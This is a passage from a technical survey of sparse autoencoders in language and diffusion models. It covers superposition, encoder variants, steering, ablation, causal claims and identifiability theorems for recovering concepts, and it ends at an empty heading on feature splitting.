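# Sparse autoencoders and causally related concepts in deep generative models

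## Generative models, concepts and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. The larger network computes a vector, called an activation, at each layer for each word fragment or image position. The autoencoder rewrites that vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction belongs to a feature, and the inputs that switch a feature on often share something people can name, such as Korean text, the past tense or fur. The method spread through research on language models from 2023 onwards, and researchers now also apply it to image generators.

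A concept is a property that a person can name and that an input or output may have. A feature's label is weak evidence that the feature matches the concept it names. A feature labelled "fur" may be active on photographs of cats for some other reason, and increasing its activation may leave the picture unchanged or change the animal's species along with its coat. The open questions are how closely features match concepts, whether changing a feature controls the matching concept in the output, and whether features can be used to find which concepts cause which.

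### How the models produce output

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector of $d$ numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer updates each vector using the vector itself and, through a mechanism called attention, the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. An activation in a language model thus has two labels, a layer and a token.

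A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in a series of passes, the denoising steps. For training, developers mix an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t \epsilon,$$

where the step number $t$ fixes how much picture ($a_t$) and how much noise ($s_t$) the mixture holds. The network learns to estimate $\epsilon$ from the mixture, the step number and usually a text prompt. Generation starts from pure noise. The network's estimate $\hat\epsilon$ implies a guess at the finished picture, $(x_t - s_t\hat\epsilon)/a_t$. The sampling program moves the mixture part of the way towards that guess and then runs the same network on the slightly cleaner result. (Many systems do all this on a compressed grid and decode it into pixels at the end.) An activation here has three labels: a layer, a position in the grid and a denoising step. The same feature can therefore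 be active at step 5 and silent at step 40 for the same patch of the same image.

Within one forward pass, each layer can affect only later layers. In a standard diffusion model, one step affects the next only through the partly denoised image. In a language model, the activations of earlier tokens can also affect later tokens through attention. Any causal arrow between two features has to follow this order.

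### Superposition

A single neuron, which is one coordinate of an activation, usually doesn't correspond to a single concept. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) cites a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They assume that a network represents each property as a direction, so that an activation is a sum $\sum_i x_i w_i$ of directions $w_i$ with strengths $x_i$. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. If the directions can overlap slightly, a network can represent far more properties than it has neurons, and most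 neurons must then help represent several. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the feature directions, which are learned in training, need not line up with the coordinate axes, which are set by the architecture.

Representing more concepts than there are dimensions causes interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose red, green and blue point 120 degrees apart, each with length 1, and a later layer reads a colour's strength by projecting the activation onto that colour's direction. If only red is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others. The nonlinearity ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings. If red and green are both present at strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works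 well only if colours rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues found that a small network learned this trade-off in training. The network had to store five properties of differing importance in two dimensions. When the properties were nearly always present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. These were tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over to real ones.

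### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions from a large set, one can try to recover the directions and their strengths. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was among the first works to do this for language models, using nothing but unlabelled activations. The standard autoencoder has two parts. For an activation $h$ with $d$ numbers, the encoder computes a list $z$ of $m$ feature values, with $m$ much larger than $d$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

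$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat h = b + Dz.$$

The matrix $W$ and the vectors $b$ and $c$ are learned parameters. So is $D$, the dictionary, whose columns are the feature directions. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The left-hand term measures how much of the activation the decoder fails to reconstruct. The right-hand term sums the feature values, weighted by $\lambda$. The loss has no explicit term for concepts. The hope is that a short description in terms of reusable directions will also be a description in concepts. Whether it is remains a question of identifiability, that is, whether the data and stated assumptions fix the concepts uniquely up to reordering and rescaling.

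Four ways of enforcing sparsity are in common use:

- L1, the penalty in the loss above, charges for the total size of the feature values. It needs decoder columns of fixed length, since otherwise training could shrink the values and lengthen the columns to compensate.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest feature values for each activation and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ activations, so that some activations get more than $k$ features and others fewer.
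- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, sets any value below it to zero, and charges for the number of active features instead of their size.

The later variants exist largely because L1 pulls every active value towards zero, including the values that the reconstruction needs. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this with TopK in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, and Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) did so with JumpReLU in *Jumping Ahead*. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, objected to TopK's fixed quota for each activation and applied the quota across the whole batch instead. The number of active features per activation then ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a single threshold learned beforehand replaces the batch quota, because otherwise an activation's features would depend on the other activations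 in the batch.

None of the variants is best on every measure. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK rebuilt the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B more accurately than JumpReLU at every sparsity level they tried. But when the rebuilt activations were put back into the model, BatchTopK's harmed its predictions less than JumpReLU's only at the sparsest setting, an average of 16 active features. Neither measure tests whether the features are the right ones.

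The part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct can be large. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the real activations with its reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Anyone who edits features has to decide what to do with the missing part.

### A worked example

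Take activations with two numbers and a dictionary of three directions, each of length 1: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Set $b$ to zero. The activation $h = (1.2, 1.6)$ has two exact descriptions:

$$h = 1.2\,d_1 + 1.6\,d_2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad h = 2\,d_3 .$$

One encoding uses two features whose values add up to 2.8, while the other uses a single feature with a value of 2. The single feature has the lower penalty, whether the penalty is based on the size of the values or the number of features used.

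If the encoder projects $h$ onto each direction, the scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. All are positive, so a plain ReLU would leave all three features on and the decoder would return $(2.4, 3.2)$, which is twice $h$. TopK with $k = 1$ and JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.8 both keep only the 2.0 and reconstruct $h$ exactly. Under L1, the best strength for $d_3$ is $2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ that is 1.9, and the reconstruction is $(1.14, 1.52)$, which shows the shrinkage that the other variants avoid.

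Sparsity selects $d_3$ because it gives the shorter description, but this does not show that the network itself used $d_3$. If $d_1$ stood for "red" and $d_2$ for "round", a red, round object could produce the same activation, and the autoencoder would encode it as $d_3$.

### Steering and ablation

Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation while the model generates: $h' = h + \alpha d_i$. With $\alpha = 1$, adding $d_1$ turns $(1.2, 1.6)$ into $(2.2, 1.6)$. The projection onto $d_1$ rises by 1, as intended, and the projection onto $d_2$ stays at 1.6. But the projection onto $d_3$ also rises, from 2.0 to 2.6, because $d_1$ and $d_3$ are not perpendicular. This unintended change affects any later layer that reads $d_3$. In a real dictionary with thousands of overlapping directions, some unintended changes are unavoidable.

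Ablation sets a feature's value to zero, or to some reference value, to see what changes. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list the usual replacements for an activation: zero, the average over a dataset, or the value from a run on a different input. They demonstrate the last of these on a network that classifies sounds. In a run on the sound of rain, they replaced one module's output with its output from a run on the sound of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, enough to change the network's answer from correct to incorrect.

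With features there is a trap. The obvious procedure is to encode $h$, change $z$ to $z'$, and give the model $b + Dz'$. That also throws away everything the autoencoder failed to rebuild, so the measured effect mixes the edit with the loss. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the form that avoids this:

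$$h' = h + D(z' - z).$$

Suppose the true activation is $(1.3, 1.6)$ and the autoencoder reconstructs it as $2d_3 = (1.2, 1.6)$. Ablating $d_3$ with the formula leaves $(0.1, 0)$, the part the dictionary could not express, whereas the careless version leaves $(0, 0)$. Even the careful version can produce an activation unlike any that occurs in ordinary use, and the model's behaviour on such an activation may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

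### Some causal vocabulary

A representation is *disentangled* when each unit represents only one concept. By analogy, shower controls are disentangled if one changes only the temperature and the other only the flow, whereas separate hot and cold taps are entangled because turning either one changes both.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside instead of observing it. Rain is more likely when a barometer's needle drops, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not affect the weather. In standard notation, $p(\text{rain} \mid \text{needle low})$ is the probability of rain when the needle is observed to be low, and $p(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{needle} := \text{low}))$ is the probability of rain when someone has forced it there.

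A *causal graph* draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For the barometer, air pressure has one arrow to the needle and one to the rain, and no arrow joins needle and rain. Behind the drawing stands a set of equations, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* as

$$Z_j := m_j\big(Z_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}, \epsilon_j\big).$$

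Each variable $Z_j$ is a function $m_j$ of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and a noise term independent of the other noise terms. An intervention on $Z_j$ replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

Air pressure is a *common cause* of the barometer needle's position and the rain. A common cause makes two things go together even when neither affects the other. Two unrelated things can also become linked if we look only at cases where their *common effect* occurred. A flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting, and they are unrelated among cars in general. Among cars that will not start, though, finding petrol in the tank makes a flat battery more likely. Image collections can contain links of this kind because somebody chose the pictures. If an archive accepts only photographs that are beautiful or historically important,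 beauty and importance will be negatively correlated inside it even if they are unrelated outside.

### Three causal claims

A portrait generator's sparse autoencoder might have one feature that people label "old" and another that they label "grey hair". The claim that "old causes grey hair in the model" could then mean that raising the "old" feature puts grey hair in the finished picture, that the "old" feature in one layer raises the "grey hair" feature in a later one, or that the model has captured the fact that people's hair turns grey as they age. Each of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own evidence.

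The easiest claim to test is that a feature affects the *output*. One steers or ablates the feature over many prompts and compares the results with those of the unedited model. Good controls include making edits of the same size in other directions and measuring what else changed. Observing which features are active when old faces appear is not enough. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) sorts evidence into three levels: association (what occurs with what), intervention (what changes when one forces a change) and counterfactuals (what would have happened to the same input under a different setting). Evidence at one level does not support a claim at the next. A feature's label usually rests on association alone, and automatic scores for such labels can be high even on random structure.

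A successful intervention shows that changing the feature can change the output under the tested conditions, but not that the model ordinarily uses the feature to produce that output. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which it does not. In a simplified version, an activation has two coordinates. The first tracks the concept but has no effect on later layers, while the second affects later layers but is normally zero. One input gives $(1, 0)$ and another gives $(-1, 0)$. Replacing the second input's component along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ with the first input's component turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$. The second coordinate is now nonzero, so the output changes through a route that the unedited model never uses. Conversely, ablating a feature that the model does use may change nothing if another route does the same job.

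To show that one feature affects *another feature* inside the network, one has to change the earlier feature and record the later one. Observing that the two tend to be active together is not enough, since a prompt that mentions a grandfather could activate both. The effect may still pass through other features in between, so claiming a direct arrow requires holding those fixed. If the arrow is meant to explain the picture, blocking the change in the later feature should also remove the matching part of the earlier feature's effect on the output. The order of computation rules out arrows that run backwards within a pass.

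Editing the network cannot by itself settle whether one *concept* causes another in the world, because steering only shows how a trained generator responds. If few young people with grey hair appear in the training pictures, raising "grey hair" may age the whole face, although dyeing someone's hair grey does not make them older. To draw causal conclusions about the world from features, one must first show that the features measure the concepts, which is again the problem of identifiability. One must then justify the direction of causation with data from interventions on the concepts themselves, data from several settings in which the concepts vary separately, or explicit assumptions that rule out the alternatives. Common causes and selected samples can bias the inference, as with any other data.

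Published papers often blur these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half allow a stronger reading than the evidence supports. As they acknowledge, this figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, without meaning to claim causation, so it is a better measure of ambiguous wording than of error.

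## When sparsity can recover the true concepts

Researchers were trying to build generative models with one concept per unit several years before they applied sparse autoencoders to language models. The best-known attempt is the beta-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. It is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns an image $x$ into a short, noisy code $z$ and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training minimises

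$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x\mid z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes, $q$, departs from a set of independent standard Gaussians. Raising $\beta$ above 1 pushes the units of the code harder towards independence. Researchers hoped that independent units would correspond to independent properties of the scene, such as an object's position, size and lighting.

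In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that independence alone cannot guarantee disentanglement. If one model with independent factors fits the images, infinitely many others produce the same images with the same probabilities, but in those models every unit depends on every original factor. We cannot tell these models apart by collecting more data of the same kind. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that the random seed and training settings mattered more for disentanglement than the choice of method. Disentanglement can still occur, but only because of further assumptions about the data or the model, whether stated or not.

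### Rotating two Gaussian factors

Let $z_1$ be an object's size and $z_2$ its brightness, and suppose they are independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}.$$

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so it looks the same from every angle. Now define two new factors by rotating the old ones:

$$u_1=\cos\theta\,z_1-\sin\theta\,z_2,\qquad u_2=\sin\theta\,z_1+\cos\theta\,z_2 .$$

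Both $u_1$ and $u_2$ have variance 1, and their covariance is $\cos\theta\sin\theta-\sin\theta\cos\theta=0$. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence, so $(u_1,u_2)$ has the same distribution as $(z_1,z_2)$. A decoder that undoes the rotation before drawing produces the same pictures. But with a 45-degree rotation, raising $u_1$ by 1 increases both the object's size and its darkness by 0.71.

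Other distributions can help if the decoder is linear. When both factors are uniform, the possible pairs fill a square, and a rotation by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. Near the diamond's left or right corner, the vertical coordinate must be close to zero, so the rotated factors are no longer independent. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that independent factors can be recovered from a linear mixture, up to order, sign and scale, if at most one is Gaussian. A flexible nonlinear decoder removes this advantage. As in the impossibility proof, one can stretch each uniform factor into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and squash the results back into uniform factors. The new factors are independent, but each mixes the original two.

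*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) puts arguments of this kind into a common form. The data cannot rule out a transformation of the concepts if it keeps their distribution within the assumed class and a decoder of the assumed class can undo it. The remaining ambiguity is therefore the intersection of two sets of transformations, and a new assumption helps only if it makes that intersection smaller. In the Gaussian example, a linear decoder can undo any invertible matrix, but requiring independence and unit variance leaves only rotations and reflections. The theorem also covers noisy activations if the noise has a suitable known form, such as Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance.

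### Why sparse factors break the tie

Suppose that the factors are "red" and "round", that each is present with probability $p$ independently of the other, and that its strength varies when it is present. The average number of active factors is $2p$. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both units are active whenever either factor is, apart from coincidences of probability zero. The average number of active units is then

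$$2\big(1-(1-p)^2\big)=4p-2p^2 .$$

For $p=0.1$, the average number of active units is 0.2 before the rotation and 0.38 after it, so preferring fewer active units selects the original axes. For $p=1$, both averages are 2, and sparsity again can't distinguish the original axes from the rotated ones. Sparse data lie mostly along the original axes, which makes those axes identifiable, whereas the Gaussian data were spread equally in all directions.

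### Separate recovery and mixed recovery

Let $c_1,\dots,c_n$ be the true concepts and $\hat z_1,\dots,\hat z_n$ the learned units. The concepts are *component-wise identifiable* if every model that satisfies the assumptions and fits the data has

$$\hat z_i = h_i\big(c_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is a reordering and each $h_i$ is an invertible function of one variable. Each learned unit then carries exactly one concept. In linear models $h_i$ usually only rescales.

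Many theorems guarantee only a weaker result, $\hat z = Lc$ for some unknown invertible matrix $L$. Such a mixture loses no information. If $\hat z_1=c_1+c_2$ and $\hat z_2=c_1-c_2$, labelled examples are enough to learn that $c_1$ is half the sum of the two units. But raising $\hat z_1$ by 1 raises both concepts by 0.5, so neither unit controls a single concept. Recovery up to a linear mixture is therefore enough for reading concepts with the help of labels, but steering requires component-wise recovery.

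Experiments often measure recovery by the *mean correlation coefficient*. This is the average correlation between concepts and learned units when each concept is paired with a different unit to make that average as high as possible. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. Lower scores are misleading, because two units that each mix two uncorrelated concepts equally still score 0.71.

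### More concepts than dimensions

The rotation example had as many units as factors. A sparse autoencoder has many more units than the activation has dimensions, so even the right dictionary might allow several codes for one activation. A theorem from dictionary learning, an older field that studied the same problem for signals and images, gives conditions that rule this out. Squires and Ravikumar derive this theorem from their framework.

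The theorem applies to activations of the form $Gc$, where the columns of the matrix $G$ are concept directions and the vector $c$ of concept strengths has at most $s$ nonzero entries. It requires that any $2s$ columns of $G$ be linearly independent, so that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. It also requires that every combination of up to $s$ concepts occur in the data, with strengths that vary continuously. Under these conditions, the data determine $G$ and $c$ up to the order and scale of the concepts, among all models of the same kind with the same number of concepts.

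To see why, suppose two codes $c$ and $c'$ give the same activation. Their difference has at most $2s$ nonzero entries, and $G$ sends it to zero. Since any $2s$ columns of $G$ are linearly independent, the difference must be zero, so each activation has only one sparse code. Now suppose two dictionaries both fit the data. The map from one set of codes to the other is linear, and it sends codes with at most $s$ active entries to codes that also have at most $s$. Take $s=2$ and the concepts red, round and large. The map sends the plane of red-and-round codes to a plane spanned by two axes, and it does the same with the plane of red-and-large codes. These two planes meet in the red axis, so their images also meet in an axis. Each axis therefore goes to an axis, and the map can only reorder and rescale the concepts.

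Any two of the three directions in the earlier worked example, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, are independent, so the codes are unique as long as only one concept is ever active. If two can be active at once, the theorem requires four independent directions, but a plane has at most two. This is why a red, round object could be mistaken for a single third concept. In general, the theorem can apply to an activation with $d$ numbers only if at most $d/2$ concepts are active at once.

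Ordinary autoencoder training does not enforce the condition on the columns, and Squires and Ravikumar suggest testing it afterwards. An exact test is NP-hard, and so impractical for large dictionaries, but some lower bounds are easy to compute. A standard one uses the largest absolute cosine $\mu$ between any two columns of unit length, and guarantees that every set of fewer than $1+1/\mu$ columns is independent. In a dictionary much wider than the activation, $\mu$ cannot fall far below $1/\sqrt d$. For $d = 2{,}500$ that is about 0.02, so even an ideally spread dictionary gets a guarantee for only about 25 active features. If a single pair of columns has a cosine of 0.5, the guarantee covers only one active feature. The true dictionary may allow many more than the bound guarantees, since columns in random positions are almost certain to satisfy the exact condition. In practice the greater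 danger is a set of columns that are *nearly* dependent, because then a small reconstruction error is enough for one code to be mistaken for another.

### Learning from differences between activations

A model may know far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, but two particular texts may differ in only a few. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use this by training on the difference between two activations instead of on the activations themselves. If activations are linear in the concepts, everything that the two texts share cancels:

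$$\delta^z = A_V\,\delta^c_V .$$

Here $V$ is the set of concepts that ever change within a pair, $\delta^c_V$ lists their changes, and $A_V$ holds their directions. The encoder and decoder are linear apart from constant offsets. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of nonzero entries in the code below a limit. In practice, training instead limits the sum of the entries' absolute values, which is easier to optimise.

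The proof first shows that accurate reconstruction recovers the changes up to a linear mixture if the columns of $A_V$ are linearly independent and the changes in the data span every direction. Independence requires that the number of varying concepts not exceed the dimension of the activation. To separate the concepts, the pairs must also vary enough that, for each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed together change all the others. The sizes of the changes must also have a continuous distribution. Under these conditions, any remaining mixing would increase the average number of nonzero entries, so if the limit on that average equals its true value, the method recovers the changes up to reordering and rescaling.

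The requirement can be met even if no pair changes just one concept. Suppose the concepts are language, gender and formality. The requirement holds if each pair changes two of them and every combination of two appears among the pairs. It fails if some pairs change language and gender together and the rest change only formality, because language and gender never change separately. The concepts may also be statistically dependent, which the independence assumption behind the beta-VAE did not allow.

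Joshi and colleagues ran their main tests on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They compared their method with Gemma Scope (a public collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 models) and with a linear probe (a classifier trained on concept labels). The mean correlation coefficients were as follows.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
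| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The unsupervised method's large gain is on word pairs built to have a known number of varying concepts, where the assumptions are most plausible. On all four real datasets, the supervised probe scored higher than the unsupervised method, whose lead over Gemma Scope on refusal was smaller than the variation between runs. The probe's results for sycophancy and refusal also show that the activations contained information the unsupervised method did not isolate.

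These experiments also did not meet the theorem's assumption that the code has exactly $|V|$ units. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in real sentences, so Joshi and colleagues used as many units as the activation had dimensions. In a separate test with codes larger than $|V|$, the correlation score dropped substantially, but steering became more accurate. They suggest forming pairs by drawing any two texts from a collection, which would make the data very easy to collect. But two unrelated paragraphs may differ in thousands of ways, so the changes may not be sparse and the number of varying concepts may exceed the theorem's limit.

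### Finding the changes that alter behaviour

In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues look only for the concepts that explain one chosen behaviour. In their example, a language model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for occupations in between it is more likely to answer yes for men. Grouping the biographies by the probability of "yes" gives four classes, and two concepts, occupation and gender, account for them.

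One method assumes that the log-odds between any two classes are linear in the concepts, which is enough to recover the concepts up to a linear mixture with an offset. To separate the concepts, it also assumes that each one is the single difference between some pair of classes. For such a pair, swapping in that concept's value from an example of the other class changes the class of some inputs, while swapping in any other single concept's value never does. The method adds a small layer on top of the model's last layer and trains it to predict the class. For each pair of classes, it also picks a candidate change to one unit and searches for two examples, one from each class, whose codes differ only by that change. Under these assumptions, the method recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

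To test their method against known answers, Goyal and colleagues took activations from Llama 3.1 8B on real biographies and simulated the yes-or-no behaviour from the gender and occupation labels. Their method had a mean correlation coefficient of 0.81, compared with 0.51 for two features chosen from ordinary sparse autoencoders for how well they predicted the behaviour. This comparison favours their method because it learned from the behaviour classes and the autoencoders did not, so they also picked the autoencoder feature that best predicted each concept. On a separate measure of disentanglement, the highest autoencoder score was then 0.76, compared with 0.86 for their method.

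The simulation was built to satisfy the sparsity assumption, so it cannot show that real behaviour does. In a case study of when Llama refuses requests, the method produced two neatly aligned dimensions that Goyal and colleagues interpret as harmfulness and topic. They had no true values to compare these dimensions with, and they call the assumption unverifiable in that setting. The concepts are "causal" in the sense that they are defined by replacements in an assumed high-level model of the behaviour. Training compares existing examples and does not alter any activation inside the language model, so it yields only associations.

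### Log posteriors in language models

All the results so far assume some linear relation between concepts and activations or behaviour. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) try to derive such a relation from how language models learn. They assume that discrete concepts $c$ generate both the text so far, $x$, and the next token, $y$, and that $x$ and $y$ are independent once $c$ is known. The concepts may depend on one another through any causal graph.

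A trained model computes the log probability of $y$ as $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ minus a term that is the same for every token, where $f(x)$ is the activation at the last layer and $g(y)$ is a vector stored for the token. If the model has learned the true probabilities, Bayes' rule gives a second expression for the same quantity:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid y)\Big[\log p(y\mid c)+\log p(c\mid x)-\log p(c\mid x,y)\Big].$$

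Subtracting the equation for a reference token $y_0$ removes the shared term. With $d$ further tokens whose vectors differ from $g(y_0)$ in $d$ independent directions, one can solve for the activation:

$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(c\mid x)\big]_{\text{all } c}+b .$$

The last-layer activation is then approximately a linear function of the *log posteriors*, the logarithms of the probability of each setting of the concepts given the text. This would explain why "man" minus "woman" resembles "king" minus "queen", since each difference reflects a change in the probabilities of one concept. It would also explain why linear probes can detect concepts and why adding a direction to the activation can change them.

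The approximation depends on neglecting the term $\log p(c\mid x,y)$, which requires that the text and next token almost determine the concepts and that the probabilities $p(c\mid y)$ differ very little between the chosen tokens. But these differences are also the entries of the matrix that carries the concept information into $A$, so making them small shrinks the signal along with the error. The concept term therefore may not dominate even when the error is small.

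Even an exact equation would not separate the concepts. The list of log posteriors has one entry for every *joint* setting of the concepts, so 20 yes-or-no concepts produce over a million entries, which $A$ maps to a few thousand dimensions. The equation therefore gives a weaker kind of recovery than an invertible linear mixture would.

Liu and colleagues tested one consequence of the theory with 27 pairs of words that each differ in a single concept. For each pair, they computed the difference between the two words' activations and trained a linear classifier for the same concept. The differences aligned with the classifiers for the same concept, but mostly not with those for other concepts. This agrees with the theory but is only a weak test of it, because each classifier was trained on the same activations used to compute the difference.

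They also used the pairs to score sparse autoencoders by how well the best-matching feature correlates with the classifier's probability for a concept. Since concepts depend on one another, they proposed a *structured* autoencoder whose feature values are a sum $S+R$. The part $S$ is sparse, and a penalty on $R$ makes it low-rank, so that a few shared patterns account for it across many activations. The structured autoencoder had a higher average correlation than three ordinary variants on Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All four stayed below 0.8, even though choosing the best match from a large dictionary raises the scores. They gave no uniqueness theorem for the structured autoencoder, so the evidence for it is this comparison.

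### Separating the log posteriors

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, replaces the joint settings with individual concepts. If the preceding text alone almost determines every concept, the activation is approximately a linear mixture of the individual concepts' log posteriors. Twenty yes-or-no concepts then need 40 entries instead of about a million, and it may be possible to unmix them.

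Concept Component Analysis applies its sparsity penalty after an approximate exponential, which turns log probabilities back into something like probabilities. This step is needed because zero means "inactive" in an ordinary autoencoder, but a log probability of zero means that a concept value is certainly present, and an absent one has a large negative number. The method also drops the ReLU from the encoder and adds normalisation to limit overfitting.

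The argument for uniqueness is weaker than the argument for the mixture. The paper relies on dictionary-learning theory, but the theorem above requires the numbers in the linear sum to be sparse, and here they are log posteriors, most of which are far from zero. When concepts have two values, the full list of probabilities isn't sparse either, because one of each concept's two probabilities is always close to one. Proving uniqueness for this penalty would require a different argument.

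In tests on Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, the best version of the new method reached average correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 with supervised estimates of the log posteriors, while ordinary sparse autoencoders reached 0.60 to 0.70. This measure favors the new method, which is designed to recover log posteriors. Liu and colleagues also ran a more neutral test, using the features to train classifiers from a few examples on 113 datasets. The new features often did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did better on nearly all of eight datasets whose test data differed from the training data.

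### Recovering only chosen concepts

In 2024 Goutham Rajendran and colleagues aimed to recover only certain concepts rather than every underlying variable. Their theory treats a concept as a linear function of those variables and uses several datasets, each gathered under a condition on some concept. For instance, one dataset might contain only texts with a positive tone. According to Joshi and colleagues' summary, this recovers the subspaces that represent those concepts, up to linear transformations, though the remaining variables can stay entangled.

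This approach suits someone who wants to control tone and doesn't need the model's other concepts to have separate units. But a person has to choose the concepts and collect data for each, so the method cannot discover concepts that nobody thought of. It also requires the observed data to determine the underlying variables exactly, and it treats text as continuous. Liu and colleagues object to both, because one sentence can have several meanings and the words may not reveal the speaker's intention.

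The decoder can also be sparse instead of the code. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Gemma Moran and colleagues for models in which each observed variable depends on only a few factors. The result guarantees recovery of the factors up to order and scale, even when the dependence is nonlinear. A theorem by Kong and others, discussed in a later section, covers concepts arranged in a hierarchy. It relies on different assumptions and is meant for image generators.

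### Ordinary autoencoders on ordinary data

An ordinary sparse autoencoder meets some of these conditions by construction. Its decoder is linear, and TopK, unlike L1 and BatchTopK, strictly limits the number of active features for each activation. But the theorems also require the activations themselves to be a linear sum of a few concepts, which the autoencoder's design cannot ensure. The theoretical case for linearity is strongest at a language model's last layer. The results on log posteriors apply only there, and not to diffusion models, which do not predict a next token. The dictionary-learning theorem does not depend on how the network was trained, so it would apply to an image generator's activations if they satisfied its conditions.

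Ordinary data do not meet the requirement that every combination of concepts occur. "Poodle" implies "dog", so the first concept never occurs without the second, and some other pairs are too rare to appear in a finite sample. Real autoencoders also do not reconstruct activations perfectly. Squires and Ravikumar list as an open problem what one can conclude when no model in the assumed class fits exactly. Joshi and colleagues cite a proof that the usual simple, single-pass encoders cannot always find the best sparse code, even when the dictionary is recoverable.

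Other conditions cannot be checked directly. The dictionary should have as many features as there are concepts, and the permitted number of active features should match the number of concepts present, but nobody can count the concepts in either case. One indirect check is to train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points. If the two dictionaries differ by more than the order and scale of their features, either some condition has failed or training has not found the optimum. Squires and Ravikumar cite studies in which the dictionaries differ greatly. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the conditions hold, because both runs can be wrong in the same way.

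In these uniqueness theorems, the "true concepts" are whatever variables generate the activations in the assumed way. If the conditions hold, the autoencoder will find those variables, but they need not be properties that a person would recognise or name. The theorems also do not show which concepts cause which, although several of them allow any pattern of dependence among the concepts.

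## How learned features depart from single concepts

Hierarchies of concepts, such as dogs and poodles, break the dictionary-learning theorem's requirement that every combination of concepts occur, and they lead to splitting and absorption, two common faults in learned dictionaries. Other faults come from the random starting point of training, the design of the encoder, and concepts that do not lie along a single direction.

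### Feature splitting

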